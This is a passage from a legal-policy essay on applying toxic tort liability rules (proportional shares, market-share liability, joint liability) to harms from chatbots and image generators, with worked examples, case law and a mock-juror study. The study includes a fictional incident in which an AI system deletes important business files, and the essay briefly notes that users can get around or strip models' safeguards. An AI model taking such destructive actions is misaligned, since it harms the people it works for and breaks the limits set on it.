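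He would have a court estimate the total loss of 1,000 customers and divide it among all 5,000, so that each receives 20 per cent of a full award. Rosenberg's proportional liability gives the same figure, because the relative risk is 5,000/4,000, or 1.25, and the probability of causation is therefore 20 per cent. If a bad recommendation costs a customer $1,000, the firm has caused a loss of $1 million, and the possible rules compare as follows.

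| Rule | Each of the 5,000 customers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer must prove causation as more likely than not | $0 | $0 |
| The court presumes that the chatbot misled every customer | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Each customer receives a proportional share | $200 | $1 million |

Wilf-Townsend concedes that his rule would fully compensate nobody and would pay 4,000 people who in some sense do not deserve it. He argues that it may still be the most workable option when individual proof is impossible, because the alternatives are to pay nobody or pay everybody in full. The firm would also bear the cost of the harm it did and no more. A presumption in every customer's favour could be especially harsh on a company whose system was biased in only a small fraction of decisions.

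He also accepts that judges have been reluctant to adopt Rosenberg's scheme for mass torts. He puts more hope in new AI legislation, since many proposals would require audits, which can detect bias across a group of users. An audit could supply the kind of estimate that the Agent Orange litigation lacked.

Software may even allow individual proof in some cases. Wilf-Townsend imagines a cancer-screening program that falls below the professional standard of care. If the provider has kept the patients' data, experts could run it through an adequate program and see whose cancer the original should have caught. Veterans exposed to Agent Orange had no comparable way to test what would have happened to them without the exposure. The method is less reliable where several adequate programs would disagree, as in the moderation example.

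If the developer is also unknown, Weinstein's plan for Agent Orange suggests how Lior's and Wilf-Townsend's proposals could fit together. Suppose researchers find 10,000 cases of an illness among users of several companies' chatbots, where they would have expected 8,000. At a loss of $50,000 per case, the companies would owe $100 million for the extra 2,000 cases, and each of the 10,000 patients would receive $10,000. A company with 60 per cent of the market would pay $60 million, or more if its chatbot was more dangerous than the others.

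### Harm that exists only in the aggregate

Wilf-Townsend describes a stranger problem, which he calls an "aggregate wrong". In one example, a company breaks the law by training a language model on the books of a group of authors, each of whom has written one unsuccessful book. The authors sue for unjust enrichment, a claim to the profits a defendant made from its wrong. The company shows that the model would have worked just as well and earned just as much without any one author's book. The authors show that with none of their books, the model would have been too poor to sell.

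No author has a good claim alone, because the company made no money from her book in particular, but it would have made no profit without the books as a whole. Toxic tort law includes the reverse of this case, where many claimants face one defendant. In the toxic tort version, one claimant faces many defendants because several chemical exposures together caused her cancer, although none would have done so alone.

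The authors cannot rely on the proportional rule, because it divides a loss that certain members of the group actually suffered. Class action law is also of little help to them. It generally combines claims that members could each bring alone, and does not create a group claim when no member has one. Wilf-Townsend thinks courts could perhaps stretch unjust enrichment, which judges have always applied flexibly, but that other claims of this kind might need legislation. He suggests personal data raises the same problem, because one person's data may be almost worthless while the data of millions is valuable.

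### How AI helps and hinders class actions

These group remedies depend on aggregation, and so do many ordinary claims against AI companies, because a class can share the cost of the experts needed to explain an algorithm. A claim worth $100,000 makes sense if it costs $30,000 to pursue, but not if those experts raise the cost to $200,000.

Wilf-Townsend argues that AI makes class actions easier in one way and harder in another. Scale makes them easier, because one system can make decisions about many people. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action over sex discrimination largely because so many different managers had made the decisions. If one algorithm had made them, the claimants could have tested it once on behalf of everyone. Tenants are taking a similar approach against landlords who allegedly let the software company RealPage set their rents. The landlords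 reply that the software only made recommendations, which they were each free to reject.

Personalisation can make it harder for people to bring their claims together. When a company replaces a standard web page with a chatbot, every customer reads something different. If customers claim that the chatbot deceived them, the court may have to examine each conversation, and may then refuse to hear the claims together. Wilf-Townsend cautions against exaggerating this problem, since human advisers also say different things to different clients. The difficulty grows only where AI replaces something that used to be uniform.

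He describes two ways for lawmakers to reduce it. The first is to place liability "upstream", on the company that developed the system. Copyright suits against AI companies show the difference this makes. A claim that a company unlawfully trained its model on a collection of books raises much the same question for every author, but a claim that the model's output copies those books may require a judge to compare the texts one by one and consider what each user asked for.

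The second approach is to make a company liable for using an unlawful tool, whatever the result. An example is Baker v. CVS, a proposed class action in Massachusetts. The pharmacy chain had job applicants answer questions on video, and AI software allegedly assessed their honesty. The claimant argues that this was a lie detector test, which Massachusetts employers may not require. If he is right, the company is liable to everyone who took the test, and no one has to work out who would otherwise have been hired.

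Upstream liability gives claimants a common question about the developer's conduct, but it does not identify the people the system harmed. Liability for the tool itself removes that problem but loses the main advantage of Rosenberg's approach, because the damages no longer have to match the harm. The brokerage firm might owe a fixed sum to every customer who used its chatbot, including those who received good advice. Federal courts also require each claimant to have suffered a real injury, so some of these claims could fail there.

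### Several companies behind one system

Often a claimant will know which AI system harmed her but not how much each company behind it contributed. One company may have supplied the data, another trained the model, and a third adapted it for customers. This resembles the asbestos cases more than the DES cases. Proposals for dealing with it disagree on whether each company should pay only its share, as the English courts and Parliament disagreed over asbestos.

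Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, considers AI harms good candidates for existing rules on uncertain causation, and wants lawyers to examine those rules before they reinvent tort law. One such rule comes from the Principles of European Tort Law, a model code drafted by legal scholars. When any of several activities could have caused the damage alone, the code treats each as a cause in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the damage. Kim adds that estimating these likelihoods requires good records of how developers trained the model and how the product operated.

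Hilbert also favours dividing liability into shares, and draws on American environmental law to set them. In his account of the Superfund programme for cleaning up polluted land, each contributor must pay its share unless it proves otherwise. He also offers two models for a common fund, the tax on vaccine doses that pays for vaccine injuries and the insurance pool to which nuclear operators must contribute. About 60 per cent of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that a vaccine caused the injury. Like the veterans' benefits for Agent Orange, these payments avoid having to prove causation, but Hilbert sees such funds as a supplement to fault-based lawsuits, not a substitute.

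Others want any responsible company to be liable for the whole loss. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, raises the concern that jurors shift blame from an AI system to its user, who may be unable to pay. It proposes joint liability for negligent users of generative AI and the companies that deploy it, and cites toxic torts as a precedent. Nevada generally holds negligent defendants liable only for their own shares of the loss, but its statute makes an exception for spills of toxic substances. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would also impose joint liability on the companies behind a defective model, to the extent that each was a proximate cause of the harm. That rule would help only a claimant who knows which model harmed her.

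A second model bill from the institute, summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), treats late-appearing injuries as toxic tort law does, by giving victims six years to sue from the day they discover the injury. It would also hold developers liable without proof of a defect. But it covers only catastrophes, such as an event or a 12-month period in which a model causes at least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, so a system that killed 60 people a year for a decade would never reach the threshold for deaths.

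## The case against, and the evidence on the disputed points

The case for borrowing from toxic tort law depends on disputable factual assumptions, some of which fit AI badly. Market-share liability assumes that rival companies' products are about equally dangerous and that the claimant cannot find out whose product harmed her. Proportional liability assumes that someone can estimate how much of the harm would have happened anyway.

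### Are AI models interchangeable?

Lior relies on the similarity of the technology behind different companies' systems, but products that share a technology can carry very different risks. One image generator may block requests for sexual pictures of real people while another fulfills them. Dividing damages by sales would then make the more careful company pay for harm the other caused.

The fullest reply, Rostron's 2004 article *Beyond Market Share Liability*, predates generative AI. Rostron argues that courts have used "fungible" to mean three different things: that buyers can substitute one brand for another, that nobody can tell the brands apart, or that every brand carries the same risk. Only equal risk matters for dividing damages, and courts have been inconsistent even about that. One court allowed market-share claims over petrol containing from 2 to 15 per cent MTBE, while another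 refused them because the benzene in petrol ranged from zero to 5 per cent.

Rostron would keep the principle that each maker pays for its probable share of the harm, but would let courts use better evidence than sales. One method is to multiply each maker's share of use by the risk of each use:

Maker's share of damages = (its use × its risk) / (the sum of use × risk for all makers)

Suppose image generators made by companies A, B and C account for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of use, respectively. Suppose also that, per use, B's generator is twice as likely as A's to produce a harmful image, and C's is five times as likely as A's. The last column shows how the result changes if the court finds that C's generator is only three times as risky as A's.

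| Maker | Share of use | Risk per use | Use × risk | Share of damages | Share if C's risk is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 50 | 23.8% | 29.4% |
| B | 30% | 2 | 60 | 28.6% | 35.3% |
| C | 20% | 5 | 100 | 47.6% | 35.3% |

Ordinary market-share liability would charge A half the damages, about twice what it owes with the adjustment for risk. But the adjustment also gives the companies a new reason to dispute their risk levels. On a claim of $1 million, C saves about $123,000 if it persuades the court that its risk is 3 rather than 5, and A and B must pay the difference.

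Judge William Dreier proposed this approach in 1987 in Shackil v. Lederle Laboratories. A New Jersey couple alleged that a childhood vaccine had caused their daughter's brain damage, but they could not identify its maker. Eli Lilly made its version by a different process and claimed that it was markedly safer than its competitors' vaccines. Dreier would have started from market shares and reduced the share of any company that proved a lower rate of injury. Neither of the other two judges on the panel endorsed his theory, and the state's supreme court dismissed the claims in 1989. The court objected that the vaccines were not identical, which Rostron considers irrelevant because Dreier had designed his rule for products that differ. The court also feared that liability would threaten the supply of vaccines, and noted that a federal fund already compensated victims.

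Dreier's plan was feasible because the vaccine makers kept records of brain injuries. AI developers could keep similar records, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would require them to. Dreier also gave safer companies a reason to produce their figures, because a company would pay its market share unless its records proved that its risk was lower. AI developers' figures would still need checking, because a developer that searches harder for harmful incidents will find more of them.

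Another method divides the untraceable injuries in the same proportions as the traceable ones, rather than by sales. Rostron, who had represented plaintiffs in gun cases, proposed it for shootings in which nobody recovers the weapon. The federal firearms agency traced more than 240,000 guns in the 2002 fiscal year. Rifles and shotguns made up over half of American gun sales but less than a quarter of the traced guns, so sales would have been a poor guide to the role of long guns in crime. Plaintiffs in a few cases suggested using the trace data, without success.

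The method would work less well for AI images. Every gun carries its maker's name and a serial number, so even a trace that fails to find the buyer identifies the manufacturer. If only some companies label their images, most traceable cases will involve those companies. Courts would then make the more careful companies pay too much in damages.

Rostron accepts that the claimant must prove every company in the group sold a defective product or otherwise acted wrongfully, and this rule may be a bigger obstacle than measurement. If Eli Lilly's vaccine was not defective, the couple's claim against all the makers should have failed, unless Lilly could show that their daughter did not receive its vaccine. A California court rejected a market-share claim over polio vaccine because the alleged fault lay in one unknown maker's production, not in the vaccine generally. If five image generators have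 reasonable safeguards and a sixth has none, a victim who cannot rule out the first five has no claim under Rostron's theory.

### Is the developer really unknown?

Unlike the DES daughters, a chatbot user usually knows which company made the product, and AI companies store what users type, partly to train later models. Someone harmed by her own conversations will therefore seldom need market-share liability. Even in Shackil, Rostron doubts that the nature of the product made its maker impossible to identify, because federal rules required manufacturers to keep records of each batch for five years. The parents did not connect the injury with the vaccine until about 12 years later, too late to use those records.

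The problem is more serious when a stranger uses the system to harm someone else. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would treat an image generator as defective if it lets people make untraceable sexual deepfakes. They say a safer generator should record who made each such image, for example through registered accounts or the user's internet address. It should also prevent users from depicting identifiable people, perhaps by accepting only written descriptions, not uploaded photographs. They would require fewer safeguards for harmless pictures.

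These records would identify the user more often than they would establish the developer's share of responsibility. A company that had adopted reasonable safeguards would owe nothing even if someone made a harmful image, and the user might have no money. The proposal therefore does more to prevent deepfakes than to compensate everyone they harm. According to the proposal, even small obstacles would discourage most people who make these images casually, many of whom are teenagers.

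It also does not help a victim who does not know which generator a stranger used. The lack of tracing that makes the product defective also makes it harder for her to identify the company to sue. A company that labels every image could cite a missing label as evidence that the image came from another generator, much as a DES maker in California could escape liability by proving that its pills were a different colour. That evidence is weak if users can easily remove the label.

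Determined users can get around a model's safeguards, as Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone who downloads an open-source model may be able to remove them. They suggest either holding the person who changed the code liable or treating the original developer as careful enough if its licence prohibits the change. Neither approach gives a victim a solvent defendant when an anonymous programmer breaks the licence. These cases are the most like the DES litigation, but a victim who turned to market-share liability would still have to prove that every possible developer was at fault.

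Gordon-Tapiero (2025), in *Unreal and Unjust*, proposes using unjust enrichment claims to take the profits of companies that develop deepfake technology. The claimant would have to show that the company gained something, that the gain came at her expense, and that it was unjust. She would not have to calculate her own loss or prove how much the developer, the user and the website each contributed to it. Gordon-Tapiero's examples of possible gains are subscription fees, data from users' prompts, higher company valuations and money saved by omitting safeguards.

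This makes it easier to choose the developer over the user as the defendant, but it does not show which of several developers profited at a particular victim's expense. The gain also cannot simply be read from a company's accounts. OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion in March 2025 reflected far more than fake images. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues describe two possible measures, the cost of the missing safeguards and all the profits from the unsafe product. Suppose a company saves $2 million by leaving out a safeguard, makes $500 million in profit from the generator and causes $100 million of harm. It would pay $2 million under the first measure and $500 million under the second. Proportional liability tries to match the payment to the harm, but neither of these measures does. A developer that gives its model away may also have little profit to take.

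### Is there an unexposed group, and a legal injury?

Rostron calls the DES daughters' rare cancer a "signature injury", meaning one that points strongly to its cause, and doubts that his own theory can help people without one. In his example of air pollution, a court might work out how much each factory emitted but still not know whether pollution caused a particular claimant's asthma, and the two uncertainties multiply. Any attempt to combine market shares with proportional awards for AI could face the same problem, because self-harm, depression and psychosis all occur without chatbots.

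A family suing over a chatbot's part in a relative's self-harm has a legally recognised injury, an identifiable victim and perhaps a record of the conversations. An unexposed group also exists, at least for now. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that almost half of American adults had used generative AI chatbots by June 2026, so roughly half had not.

Comparing chatbot users with non-users could still mislead a court. People choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who confide in one may already be lonelier or more distressed than those who do not. A higher rate of self-harm among users could therefore reflect their earlier loneliness or distress rather than harm from the chatbot. Asbestos exposure differs in this respect, since developing lung cancer did not lead people to work in shipyards.

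Comparing national rates before and after chatbots arrived avoids that problem but makes the effect harder to see. If half the population uses chatbots and users' risk rises by 50 per cent, the national rate rises by only 25 per cent. Other social changes could hide or produce an increase of that size. The unexposed group will also shrink as more people use chatbots.

A conversation log may partly make up for weak statistical evidence, because it can show that a chatbot encouraged a specific act shortly before a person carried it out. A tumour, by contrast, contains no record of which company's asbestos fibre started it. A jury could treat the log as evidence of specific causation, although the chatbot's company could still argue that the person would have acted the same way without it.

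Researchers may be able to estimate how many jobs AI has eliminated by comparing firms that adopted it with firms that did not. But an employer that replaces workers with software has ordinarily committed no tort against them, so even an exact estimate would not give them a claim. Toxic tort doctrines would not change this, because they only help plaintiffs prove who caused a legal wrong.

Damage to public debate has no comparison group, because people who have never used AI share the same elections and much of the same news as everyone else in their country. It also lacks an individual injury. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues expect courts to reject a duty of care here because no specific person suffers "harm to democracy", and American law gives political speech especially strong protection. Gordon-Tapiero proposes instead that state attorneys general sue for the developers' profits, as they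 have done in tobacco cases. That would provide a claimant, but a court would still have to decide which profits came from political deepfakes and why they were unjust.

### What the first cases test

A trial over social media offers some evidence of how juries treat psychological harm from a digital product. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). She said she became addicted as a child. The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026, and both companies appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

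The verdict is relevant to whether one person can convince a jury that a digital service damaged her mental health, even though such problems have many causes. The woman knew whose services she had used, so the case does not test what to do when the developer is unknown. She also did not have to show that Instagram and YouTube were equally risky, as she would have if damages were to be divided by market share. Nor does the verdict show how often social media harms its users, which a court would need to know to calculate proportional awards for a larger group.

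In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that the company's AI companion app was a product for claims about defects in the app. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues consider this important because the legal status of software in the United States is otherwise unclear, and a leading legal guide defines a product as something tangible. The ruling allows a claimant to argue that the design was defective, but does not establish that the design caused an injury.

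If more of these cases reach juries, the jurors will often have to divide fault among a company, a user and the victim. To test how they might do this, Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans each judge two of four fictional incidents. In one, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and in another, an AI system deleted important business files. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

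Of the 190 participants whose answers to both accidents passed an attention check, 69 (36 per cent) had blamed the AI for at least one accident, giving 97 such answers in total. In 71 of these, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim, the user or both, although the company could have absorbed it all. Much of this was rescaling, in which everyone's share grew in proportion. After the researchers allowed for rescaling, the victim or user still received extra blame in 26 of the 95 answers for which they could do the calculation.

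Three participants' answers show how much this can cost a victim. Each participant first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 per cent to the company, 35 per cent to the user and 15 per cent to the AI. The table shows their second answers and what a victim who lost $100,000 would collect if the user had no money.

| | Victim's fault | Company's fault | User's fault | Collected under several liability | Collected under joint liability |
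|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint liability protects the victim if the user is insolvent, but it doesn't stop jurors from shifting blame to the victim. It could also tempt jurors to find a blameless company slightly at fault so that someone can pay. The experiment tested this by telling some participants about the rule and showing them the resulting payments. This information increased findings of fault against the company by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5).

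Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault in this way. Their evidence is reassuring but limited, because the interval is consistent with a modest effect and the participants answered online without deliberating as a jury. Each accident also involved only one AI company, so the results are weak evidence of how jurors would divide fault between rival developers, or between a developer and the business that adapted its model.

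### Rules made by legislatures

Legislatures have begun to choose between joint liability and separate shares for AI. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it applies to AI products released from 9 December 2026 and does not require a victim to prove that the producer was careless. Companies liable under it for the same damage are jointly liable, but this, like the Future of Life Institute's bill, does not help a victim who cannot tell whose model harmed her. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 instead divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It does so in discrimination cases over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced.

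Regulators can also act before anyone suffers harm. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues see product liability as a temporary measure until legislators set rules for generative AI, and they recommend requiring some form of watermarking. If labelling stays voluntary, some companies might attract customers because their images are hard to trace. A regulator could require labels without estimating anyone's market share or finding an unexposed group. The labels would also help later victims identify the developer, if nobody had removed them.
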